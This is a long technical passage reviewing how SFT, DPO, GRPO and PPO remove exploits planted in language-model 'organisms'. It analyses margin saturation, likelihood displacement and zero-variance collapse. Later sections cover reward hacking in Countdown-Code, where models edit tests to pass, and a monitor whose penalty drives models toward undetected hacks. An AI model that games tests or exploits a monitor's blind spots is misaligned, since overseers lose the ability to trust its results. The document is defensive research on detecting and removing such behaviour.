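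The negative loss has at least two possible explanations. The researchers may have plotted a different quantity and mislabelled it as the loss, which would be harmless. Or the training code for GPT-OSS-20B, which ran on the cloud service Tinker, may have minimised something other than the standard DPO loss. In that case, the three DPO results for this model, including the success on metadata, would not be results for standard DPO. The researchers trained the small models on a separate, local set-up, so the negative loss is no reason to doubt those models' results.

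### Did SFT restore the original behaviour?

The researchers compared the cleaned organisms with models that had never had an exploit planted, because a model's exploit rate can fall without the model returning to normal. They do not name the model used in this comparison, but the figures after DPO match those for Qwen3-4B. "Capability SFT" in the table is ordinary fine-tuning that was not meant to remove the exploit.

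| Exploit rate | Grader code | Metadata | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploit planted | 33.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| No exploit planted, then capability SFT | 27.8% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
| Exploit planted, then SFT cleanup | 34.3% | 26.4% | 29.4% |
| Exploit planted, then DPO cleanup | 100.0% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

After SFT cleanup, the organisms exploited the cues about as often as models without a planted exploit, or less often. The researchers take this as evidence that SFT erased the exploit rather than just suppressing it. The comparison clearly shows that DPO left the exploit in place, but it is weaker evidence that SFT erased it.

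The researchers report different baselines for the untouched Qwen3-4B and do not explain the difference. The model exploits metadata 40.0% of the time in this comparison but 13.3% elsewhere with the same cue. For grader code, the two figures are 33.0% and 19.3%. Whether SFT fully removed the planted metadata exploit depends on which baseline is used, because the model's rate after SFT was below the higher figure but about twice the lower one.

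The exploit rates are also harder to interpret because the researchers report no accuracy for the cleaned models. A model that guessed at random among four options would pick the planted one about a quarter of the time, close to the 26% to 34% in the table. Guessing can't explain the results for Llama-3.2-3B, where SFT left exploit rates of 6% to 12%. It is also unlikely to explain those for Qwen3-4B, because in experiments by He and colleagues, that model's accuracy on questions without hints was 47.4% after SFT cleanup, compared with 46.8% for the organism and 53.8% for the original.

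Even a matching exploit rate would only measure behaviour on these prompts. Two models can behave the same on a test and still differ in how quickly they would relearn the exploit.

### What further training did to the exploit

Developers often continue to train a model after fixing a fault, so the researchers trained the cleaned models again on new questions from MMLU or ARC-Challenge. They used capability SFT, outcome DPO or outcome GRPO. The two "outcome" methods presumably favour responses with the right final answer. None of this training was meant to teach the exploit again. The table gives exploit rates before and after the extra training, averaged over both small models, the three exploits and the two sources of questions.

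| Cleanup method | Capability SFT | Outcome DPO | Outcome GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.3% → 32.7% | 47.3% → 51.5% | 40.5% → 29.9% |
| DPO | 88.7% → 36.1% | 88.7% → 95.6% | 97.5% → 92.5% |
| GRPO | 70.2% → 34.9% | 70.2% → 73.3% | 70.5% → 68.3% |
| PPO | 66.9% → 35.4% | 66.9% → 69.8% | 69.5% → 69.2% |
| SDFT | 81.9% → 35.5% | 81.9% → 86.2% | 89.7% → 76.2% |

Capability SFT mostly did not bring suppressed exploits back, although the researchers had expected it to. It lowered the exploit rate by 36 points on average. The rates afterward were between 32.7% and 36.1%, so the earlier cleanup method, and whether it had worked, made little difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, capability SFT lowered the grader-code exploit rate from 97.5% to 28.0% after a failed DPO cleanup, and from 97.0% to 15.0% after a failed PPO cleanup.

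Outcome DPO raised the average rate in all five rows, but only by 3 to 7 points. After SFT cleanup, the average rose 4.2 points, while the individual rates had a spread of more than 20 points around it. Outcome GRPO had almost no effect with MMLU questions, and most of its modest reductions came with ARC-Challenge questions.

The clearest return of an exploit was in GPT-OSS-20B, where DPO cleanup had reduced the metadata exploit to 31.0% and outcome DPO brought it back to 90.5%. The model had followed such cues at a similar rate, 88.5%, before the researchers planted anything, so the later training may have restored the model's old habit more than the planted exploit. The researchers give no figure for outcome DPO after a successful SFT cleanup of the same model, so it is unclear whether DPO's suppression was especially fragile or whether outcome DPO would have undone the SFT cleanup as well.

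The success of capability SFT may make SFT's cleanup results less impressive. The researchers do not specify whether the capability data contained misleading cues. If it contained none, then fine-tuning that did not target the exploit still removed most of it, which suggests that these organisms were fragile. Basani, Tan and Li describe a similar problem in lie detection research in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*: fine-tuning a model in order to audit it can accidentally erase the planted deception and make the audit look successful. The exploits in the 2026 experiments were fragile only under some kinds of training, since they survived DPO and most of the GRPO and PPO runs.

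The exploit rates reported after SFT cleanup are inconsistent, which raises a separate doubt about SFT. The two small models average about 20% in the cleanup results but 47.3% in the measurements taken before capability SFT. The gap is larger in one set of results for Qwen3-4B, from a single seed on held-out MMLU questions. There the exploit rate fell by about 33 points to about 40% during further training, so it must have been around 73% after SFT cleanup, while the cleanup results for that model imply about 31%.

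The researchers do not explain these differences. They may have measured the cleanup results on questions closer to the training data. If so, SFT's lead over DPO would shrink from 79 points to about 41 on new questions, but the order of the methods would stay the same, since DPO-cleaned models were at 88.7% before capability SFT.

### Where the claim about off-policy data appears

The researchers attribute DPO's failure mainly to margin saturation, in which the loss settles while the probability of the exploit stays the same. They support this with a mathematical argument and present it as the reason the failure is structural. They claim only in their discussion of limitations that DPO never observes the exploit, and they say this may partly explain its weak results.

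The researchers acknowledge that the experiment might have favoured SFT. They concede that SFT is known to make models forget what they learned before, so its success in overwriting a recently planted exploit may be unsurprising. They add that the KL penalty may have limited GRPO and PPO by keeping those models close to the organism, the model with the planted exploit, and they mention DPO's off-policy data as a comparable disadvantage. The ranking may therefore partly reflect known differences in how far each method moves a model from its earlier training.

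None of the experiments test the remark. A test would compare DPO on pairs sampled from the current model with DPO on the fixed pairs, using the same loss and settings. The researchers changed the method but never the source of DPO's responses. The remark also fits poorly with their main conclusion that the training algorithm, not the data, determines whether an exploit persists. If DPO failed because its pairs came from the wrong source, the data mattered.

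The researchers do describe a case where sampling from the model could have an advantage. Their cues were short and easy to recognise, and the cleanup data included all of them. Developers who don't know what a model has learned may not think to write examples of the fault, and general safety data might not cover it. Reinforcement learning could still penalise the exploit if it appeared in the model's own responses and the reward could detect it.

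## Why can the DPO loss fall while the model keeps exploiting?

When DPO is used to remove a learned exploit, its reference model is the exploiting model, so the correct response starts out much less likely than the exploit. Its relative likelihood can rise a great deal, lowering the loss, while it remains less likely than the exploit. Each update also gets weaker as this gain grows. The researchers who ran the 2026 experiments attributed DPO's failure to this weakening, called margin saturation. Their explanation fits the arithmetic when $\beta$ is high, but not when it is low.

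### How far the margin has to grow

Suppose the exploiting model gives the exploit a probability of 0.999 and the correct answer 0.0001. The exploit is then 9,990 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 9,990 is about 9.2. The margin uses the same logarithmic units, called nats, so it must grow from 0 to about 9.2 before the two responses are equally likely.

A margin of 5 is more than half of the 9.2 needed to make the two answers equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.007, and training looks almost finished. But the exploit is still 67 times as likely as the correct answer, and the model would produce it in about 98% of samples. Nearly all of the margin has come from the correct answer's probability rising from 0.01% to about 1.5%. The exploit rate would stay close to 100% for most of the training, then drop steeply as the margin passed 9.2. So if the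 exploit rate shows no suppression after a cleanup, the margin could have moved by 5 nats or not at all.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved exactly how low the loss must go for the trained model to rank a pair correctly. If the log-probability of the rejected response exceeds that of the chosen one by $c$ in the reference model, the loss on that pair must be at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. The table applies this to $c = 9.2$ and the four values of $\beta$ that the cleanup researchers tried. The weight is the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in the DPO gradient, and it starts at 0.5. The gradient also contains a factor of $\beta$, so the last two columns give $\beta$ times the weight.

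| $\beta$ | Loss when the two responses are equally likely | Weight at that point | $\beta$ × weight at the start | $\beta$ × weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0048 |

At $\beta = 1$, the gradient has shrunk about 5,000-fold by the time the correct answer is as likely as the exploit. At $\beta = 0.01$, it has shrunk by less than 5% at that point, and the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.65. The same loss can therefore reflect very different amounts of progress, depending on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 0.34 means the correct answer has just caught up with the exploit, but at $\beta = 1$ it means the margin has reached only about 0.9.

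Ordinary preference data show the same pattern. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, on Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily. But when the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

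In a cleanup where the correct answer is always the chosen one, the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin gets. The gradient therefore always pushes the margin in the right direction, and saturation only slows progress. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) says training can become trapped among wrongly ranked pairs because the gradient weakens as the two responses approach equal probability, but "trapped" is too strong for this kind of cleanup.

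The penalised reward objective from which DPO derives can fail more completely, because even its best policy may favour the exploit. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the exploit 0, the best policy multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the exploit by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the exploit starts out 9,990 times as likely as the correct answer, it stays more likely unless $\beta$ is below about 0.11, however long training lasts.

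### Premature satisfaction and HyPO

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the early weakening of the gradient "premature satisfaction". It affects "pessimistic pairs", in which the reference model prefers the rejected response. In their example, $\beta$ is 1 and the chosen response starts 3 nats behind the rejected one. Once training has cut the gap to 1 nat, the model still prefers the rejected response, but the gradient weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119.

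Pessimistic pairs are common. The researchers examined UltraFeedback, a widely used set of rated chatbot answers, with three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference model. Even the best of the three, which had already been through preference training, preferred the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Choosing a better reference model therefore reduces the number of pessimistic pairs but still leaves many.

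Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one term of the loss. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's margin is $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and HyPO replaces it with

$$\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

HyPO matches DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. On pessimistic pairs, where the reference model prefers the rejected response, HyPO treats the reference model as neutral, so the gradient weight stays above one half until the trained model prefers the chosen response.

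With identical settings on Llama-3-8B, the trained model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. An AI judge preferred the HyPO model's answers 55.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.7% for the base version and from 40.9% to 49.5% for the instruction-tuned version. These larger gains also depended on a better reference model and an extra fixed margin. Without these additions, HyPO kept a little over half of its average lead over DPO on the Llama models.

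These experiments measure general helpfulness rather than exploit removal. In a cleanup whose rejected responses are the exploit, almost every pair would be pessimistic, so HyPO would amount to training without a reference model. A simple calculation for the example above assumes plain gradient descent and gradient vectors of constant length. Under these assumptions, HyPO at $\beta = 1$ would need about a thousandth as many updates as DPO to make the two responses equally likely. At $\beta = 0.01$, it would need only about 5% fewer, because DPO's weight hardly falls at that value.

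Another remedy keeps a reference model but updates it during training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which studies models that take images as input, shows that the gradient can vanish when a fixed reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability. Updating the reference model keeps the margin in a moderate range. In the cleanup example, resetting the reference to the current model whenever the margin reached 3 would restore the weight to 0.5 each time. At $\beta = 1$, this would cut the number of updates about 150-fold under the same assumptions. Developers who still have the model from before it learned the exploit could also use that as the reference, which would make the starting weight large instead of 0.5.

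### Does saturation explain the failed cleanup?

Saturation predicts roughly what the researchers found at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The gradient shrinks to a fraction of a percent and 2% of its initial size, respectively, which could easily leave the exploit in place after ten passes through the data. The prediction is much weaker at $\beta = 0.1$, where more than half of the gradient's strength remains when the correct answer becomes as likely as the exploit. At $\beta = 0.01$ there is almost no saturation, yet cleanup still failed.

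A larger starting gap would not change this. If the exploit began a million times as likely as the correct answer, the weight at $\beta = 0.01$ would still be about 0.47 by the time the two were equally likely. Saturation also doesn't explain why DPO removed most of the metadata exploit in GPT-OSS-20B but almost none of the grader-code exploit, since the model had used both almost every time before cleanup.

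Another possible explanation is that the updates were too small. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models training as stalling once the gradient with respect to the margin drops below a threshold, which represents noise, a shrinking learning rate and limited training time. With a large $\beta$, training stalls because of saturation. With a very small $\beta$, training never starts making progress because the initial gradient, $\beta/2$, is already below the threshold. The paper calls this a dead zone. An intermediate $\beta$ gives the largest margin.

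All four figures in the last column of the table are below 0.03, so with a threshold of 0.03, training would stall before the correct answer caught up at every value of $\beta$ in the sweep. The cause would be saturation at $\beta = 1$ and $0.5$, and the small initial gradient at $\beta = 0.01$. But the threshold would have to be high enough to stop training at $\beta = 0.1$ when the gradient had lost only 40% of its strength. The model is also an idealisation for a single pair, and nobody has measured such a threshold in these runs.

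Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This largely cancels a constant factor such as $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ should not produce small steps. The cleanup researchers do not specify their optimiser, but if they used Adam, the dead zone is a poor explanation for the failure at $\beta = 0.01$.

The learning rate remains a possible cause, since developers usually set it much lower for DPO than for SFT. Yuan, Yu and colleagues used a peak rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and tried $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO, which is 20 to 40 times lower. The cleanup researchers do not report their learning rates. If they followed the same custom, SFT moved the model much further with each update, and part of its advantage came from the learning rate. Training for ten passes instead of two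 made almost no difference, so a low learning rate could explain the continued exploiting only if it was far too low.

The other main possibility is that the pairs did not match what the model writes, as in the earlier example with three responses. The margin could then grow past 9.2 at any $\beta$ without removing the exploit, which would explain the failure at 0.01 even if training never stalled. The margin would stay small if the updates were too weak and grow large if the pairs were mismatched. The researchers could check this from the log-probabilities of the stored responses, but they report only the loss.

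### When both responses rise or fall together

The chosen response can also become less likely as the margin grows, as happened in Lambert's Olmo run and Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) traced this to what they call gradient entanglement, where the change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient.

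As before, let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. A small DPO update changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_c \approx C\left(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_r \approx C\left(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the weight. The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is large when the changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. There are three possible outcomes, and the margin grows in all of them.

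| Size of $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Between $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls faster |
| Between $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | Rises faster | Rises |

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues saw both unwanted outcomes when they used DPO to train models to summarise online posts. During training, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries rose together in Mistral 7B and fell together in Llama-3 8B.

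An experiment with GPT-2, a small model, tested what makes the inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients large. The model was trained to label short statements as positive or negative. When each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the correct label became more likely and the wrong one less likely. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response became less likely, and it fell further as the shared ending grew longer. The gradients for identical words in similar contexts point in nearly the same direction, so lowering the probability of those words in the rejected response also lowers it in the chosen one. The gradients for the words that differ point in opposing directions.

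The formula is only a first-order approximation. In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients met the condition for the chosen response's probability to rise, yet it fell. The researchers suggest that the approximation was not accurate enough in those runs. The experiment is good evidence that shared text causes displacement, but the condition does not reliably predict when displacement will happen.

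Displacement alone is unlikely to explain why DPO failed to remove the exploit. If the responses were single letters, the correct answer should have become more likely. If they contained reasoning with a lot of shared text, both responses could have become less likely. But a large fall in the exploit's probability would have reduced exploitation, unless the lost probability went to other wordings of the same answer. The small models still exploited in at least 96% of cases after DPO, which displacement could explain only if both responses became more likely or the rejected text differed from what the model wrote.

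Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turned the condition into a method for avoiding displacement. They allow different coefficients, $d_c$ and $d_r$, on the two halves of the gradient. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $g_c$ and $g_r$, and is positive, the chosen response holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls when

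$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

DPO's two coefficients are always equal, so their ratio is fixed at 1. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one and $\rho = 0.8$, the ratio has to lie between 1.6 and 2.5 to raise the chosen probability and lower the rejected one. DPO's ratio is below this range, so DPO lowers both probabilities. Reward calibration rescales the chosen and rejected terms during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the range, which is 2 in this example.

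Their clearest gain came on Mistral-7B, where calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Most of that gain came from fixing a failed run. Without calibration, the model scored 22.7% on ARC, a test of mainly four-option science questions on which guessing would give about 25%. Calibration hardly changed the scores of methods that already worked on Mistral-7B, and it improved DPO on Qwen2.5-7B by only half a point.

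Reward calibration changes the balance between the two halves of the gradient, but both halves still shrink as the margin grows. HyPO keeps the gradient large on pessimistic pairs, but its two halves stay equal, so the probabilities of both responses can still fall. A cleanup that suffered from both saturation and displacement would need both changes.

Training the two responses with separate terms can address both problems. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that DPO stops raising the probability of a refusal once it has risen somewhat relative to that of the harmful response. They combined SFT on refusals, whose coefficient stays at 1, with a separate term that lowers the probability of harmful responses. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, this combination kept the success rate low for attacks that prefill the first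 words of a harmful answer. The training also included examples of refusing after such a beginning, so the new loss was not the model's only protection.

Other work changes the DPO loss itself. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) limits how strongly the loss pushes down rejected responses, because that push can become unstable as their probability approaches zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation and gives a condition that any replacement must meet to resist displacement. The paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient, and its main experiments cover one model and one dataset. None of the published experiments described here test these remedies on a planted exploit.

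### What to measure during a cleanup

Many DPO training programs report pair accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. During a cleanup this figure means very little, because a tiny improvement on every pair brings it to 100% even if the exploit is still thousands of times as likely as the correct answer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues recommend comparing the two responses' probabilities in the trained model directly, without the reference model. They found that well-known preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly by this measure on common datasets.

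Correct ranking only describes how the model scores stored text. In the same study, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers rose together early in training, but later the ranking kept improving while the answers got worse. *ECHO* (2026) describes an extreme form of this, in which preference training gradually adds a shared shift to the model's internal states that favours one token, until the output collapses. A team that tracked only the margin might miss this collapse, which would be immediately noticeable in samples.

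The most important measurement is therefore the exploit rate in fresh samples from the current model, on prompts outside the training data. He et al. sampled answers to 200 such questions, each with and without the planted hint, and recorded accuracy in both cases and the exploit rate. Accuracy matters because a damaged model can also stop exploiting. When they tried to remove the exploit from Qwen3-4B by simply making unwanted responses less likely, the exploit rate fell to 0.3%, but so did accuracy on questions with the hint. Sample size matters too, since a model with a true exploit rate of 1.5% would show no exploits in about 5% of tests with 200 samples.

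If sampling shows that the exploit rate is not falling, log-probabilities can help explain why. A team should record the absolute log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, at intervals during training. It also helps to track the log-probabilities of a few exploit responses sampled from the model before cleanup, because the rejected responses may be worded differently. Comparing how all three change narrows down the cause.

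| Change in log-probabilities | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Neither response moves much | Too few or too small updates | A higher learning rate or longer training |
| The chosen response rises but stays well below the rejected one | The gap has not closed, perhaps because of saturation | A lower $\beta$, HyPO or a different reference model |
| The chosen response overtakes the rejected one | The rejected text is not what the model writes | Rejected responses sampled from the model |
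| Both responses fall | Displacement | Separate coefficients, or pairs with less shared text |

For long responses, the total log-probability depends mostly on wording, and small differences in style can hide a change in the answer. With multiple-choice questions, a team can avoid this by also recording the probability of each option at the point where the model gives its final answer.

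## What happens when reinforcement learning samples the exploit and penalises it?

Reinforcement learning can make an exploit less frequent when the model samples it alongside better responses, because the exploit earns a lower reward. If every sampled response is the exploit, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. Sampling the exploit on-policy therefore does not guarantee that training will reduce it.

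### How GRPO lowers an exploit

GRPO begins by sampling a group of responses to one prompt. Suppose a model answers the atmosphere question with the misleading tag eight times. Six answers follow the tag to argon, and two reason their way to nitrogen. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.25, and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43:

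$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

This gives an advantage of about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each exploit. The update raises the log-probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the exploits, in proportion to these advantages.

GRPO penalises exploits that the model itself has just written, so it avoids the mismatch that can affect fixed DPO pairs. It also avoids margin saturation, because the advantages depend only on the current group. If a later group has seven correct answers and one exploit, the exploit still gets an advantage of −2.65. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the signal from the whole group is largest when half the responses succeed.

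GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps when correct answers are rare. In the earlier example with three responses, the plain policy gradient was the SFT update multiplied by the probability $q$ of a correct answer. With large groups, the division changes that factor to $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. At $q = 0.01$, the update is about a tenth the size of the SFT update instead of a hundredth.

Like PPO, most versions of GRPO clip the ratio between a token's new and old probability, usually at 1.2. According to *DAPO* (2025), this mainly restricts unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. When training is meant to remove an exploit, the correct answer is the unlikely token, so clipping slows its rise. If developers also use a KL penalty towards the exploiting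 model, it rises more slowly still.

### When every sample is the exploit

If all eight answers follow the tag, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with equal rewards contributes no gradient except through the KL penalty. At the start of a cleanup, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL penalty has no gradient either and the model does not change. The researchers blamed this zero-variance collapse for the failed GRPO runs in the five-method experiments.

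A heavier penalty does not help when every response in the group uses the exploit. If each one earned −100 instead of 0, the mean reward would also be −100 and the advantages would still be zero. A penalty affects GRPO's update only if at least one response in the group does not receive it.

If a model exploits with probability $p$ on each independent sample, a group of $n$ responses consists entirely of exploits with probability $p^n$.

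| Chance of an exploit per sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.003 | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

With 2,000 questions, groups of eight and an exploit probability of 0.999, one pass through the data would produce about 16 groups with at least one response that doesn't use the exploit. Even these groups may provide no training signal, because if the reward is for correct answers and the one different response gives another wrong answer, all eight receive a reward of 0. Penalising only the planted answer would provide a signal, but it would favour the other wrong answer.

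Developers cannot tell from the average exploit rate how many groups will collapse. A model that exploits 90% of the time on every question will produce mixed groups more than half the time, if each group has eight responses. A model that always exploits on 90% of questions and never on the rest has the same average but produces no mixed groups. Developers can distinguish the two by sampling several responses to each question before training.

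PPO can fail for much the same reason, although it does not compare responses within a group. It subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and if every response to a question earns the same reward, the estimate converges to that value and the advantage falls to zero. Even with a non-zero advantage, a near-certain exploit is hard to make less likely, because the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, or 0.001 when $p = 0.999$.

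### Temperature, group size and a short SFT stage

Raising the sampling temperature produces more mixed groups. In a choice between two single-token answers, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$. If a model's exploit probability is 0.999 at a temperature of 1, about 0.8% of its groups of eight are mixed. This rises to 8% at a temperature of 1.5 and 22% at 2. However, a high temperature also causes more mistakes in long responses, and the samples no longer follow the model's distribution at its normal temperature. Raising the temperature may also not be enough, since one organism in the five-method experiments gave the planted answer in all 240 samples drawn at a temperature of 2.

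Larger groups help in the same way, but with an exploit probability of 0.999, a group would need about 693 samples for an even chance of including something else. DAPO discards groups in which all responses succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many responses it takes, on average, to get both a success and a failure from one prompt. At a success rate of 10%, it takes about 10.1. The same calculation gives about 1,000 at a success rate of 0.1%.

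In *DAPO*, this filtering added 8 points to the score on a mathematics competition, more than any other technique in the system. But the paper mainly deals with questions that the model already answered correctly every time, and discarding those loses little. When the goal is to remove an exploit, the filter would discard the questions on which the exploit is most firmly established.

Other remedies create a training signal even when all sampled responses get the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one that bases advantages on the model's uncertainty about each token. This may do little against an exploit whose tokens the model produces with almost no uncertainty.

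A short SFT stage avoids the problem because the model does not have to find the correct answer by sampling. If SFT lowered the exploit probability from 0.999 to 0.7, the share of all-exploit groups of eight would fall from 99% to 6%, and training could then switch to GRPO. The five-method experiments weakly support this idea, since further GRPO training lowered the average exploit rate more after SFT cleanup than after DPO cleanup.

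### Penalties in Countdown-Code

A small number of bad examples in SFT data can introduce an exploit that reinforcement learning then amplifies. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the training reward if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the researchers used only for evaluation, requires a correct solution to the original puzzle. A response that earns the training reward but not the true reward is a hack.

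The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with GRPO. After SFT on the o4-mini solutions, models that had not learned to hack with GRPO alone also did so, some within 100 steps of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96.3% of its responses when it always chose the most probable token.

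Such a rare behaviour can take hold because responses are sampled in groups. A model that hacked 1.2% of the time would produce at least one hack in about 9% of groups of eight. If the other responses in the group failed, the hack would have a large positive advantage. Rarity delays the learning of exploits and correct answers alike, but once either is sampled, the reward determines whether the update makes it more or less likely.

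Khalifa and colleagues then reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties kept the hacking rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward continued to improve. The effect also held on two sets of programming problems outside the training data. There, the researchers took the solutions that passed the visible tests and measured what share a second model classed as hacks.

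| Test set | GRPO without a penalty | GRPO with the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38% | 15% |
| LeetCode | 14% | 3% |

The remaining 15% rate on HumanEval is five times the 3% rate of the model before SFT and GRPO. The classifier is also imperfect, although its agreement with human judgements ranged from moderate to substantial.

One reason the penalty had limited effect may be that a hack always scored higher than an honest failure, which earned 0. In a group of only hacks and failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the penalty, so hacks worth 0.25 get the same advantages as hacks worth 1, apart from the effect of a small reward for correct formatting. The penalty can lower hacking only in groups where some response solves the puzzle honestly, so it is weakest on puzzles the model cannot solve.

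Removing the hacks from the SFT data before training worked better than any penalty. Hacking stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This filtering requires an exact check of every solution, done once, while the penalty needs only a program that detects changes to the files, run throughout training. Adding a prompt that forbade tampering also reduced hacking, but a strict version of the prompt reduced the true reward to zero.

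These results concern preventing an exploit rather than removing one. The model almost never hacked when GRPO began, so the penalty acted on groups of samples that still included honest attempts. Filtering the data stopped the model from learning the hack at all, which doesn't help developers whose model has already learned it. The researchers tested these training remedies on only one model, the one most prone to hacking.

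### Exploits that the penalty misses

A penalty reduces only the behaviour that the monitor detects, so it can make an undetected exploit relatively more rewarding. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with the Countdown-Code puzzle. Their monitor detected one kind of tampering and missed the others. After SFT, the model hacked in 4.7% of responses. Training with a penalty eliminated the detected kind, but the model learned an undetected kind, which it used in about 26% of responses. A developer who chose among the comparison methods using only the training reward and the detected hacks would have picked a model that hacked 28% of the time.

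An alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from each response. It adds two small sets of parameters to a frozen model, and developers delete one of them after training. Responses that the monitor flags update only the set to be deleted, while all other responses update both. In the main experiment, the researchers also trained the set they planned to keep on separate programming problems that offered no opportunity to hack.

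After deletion, the hack rate was 1.6%, below the 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles the model solved when tampering was impossible rose from 60% to 79%. The same architecture without the monitor's routing still hacked in about 22% of responses, so adding and deleting parameters alone was not enough.

GRAFT still rewards the detected hack during training, which may be why undetected hacks did not spread. Once most responses in a group earn full reward through the detected hack, an undetected one scores no better than average and has no positive advantage. Penalising the detected hack lowers that average, so an undetected hack can then gain a positive advantage.

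GRAFT can also fail when the model stops sampling honest responses. In one version of a small sorting task, the model came to attempt the hack on every prompt, so GRAFT had no honest responses to reinforce. The reward penalty did slightly better there because it lowered the reward for some hacks. As in zero-variance collapse, the model cannot learn from a better response it never samples, though here the rewards in a group can still differ.

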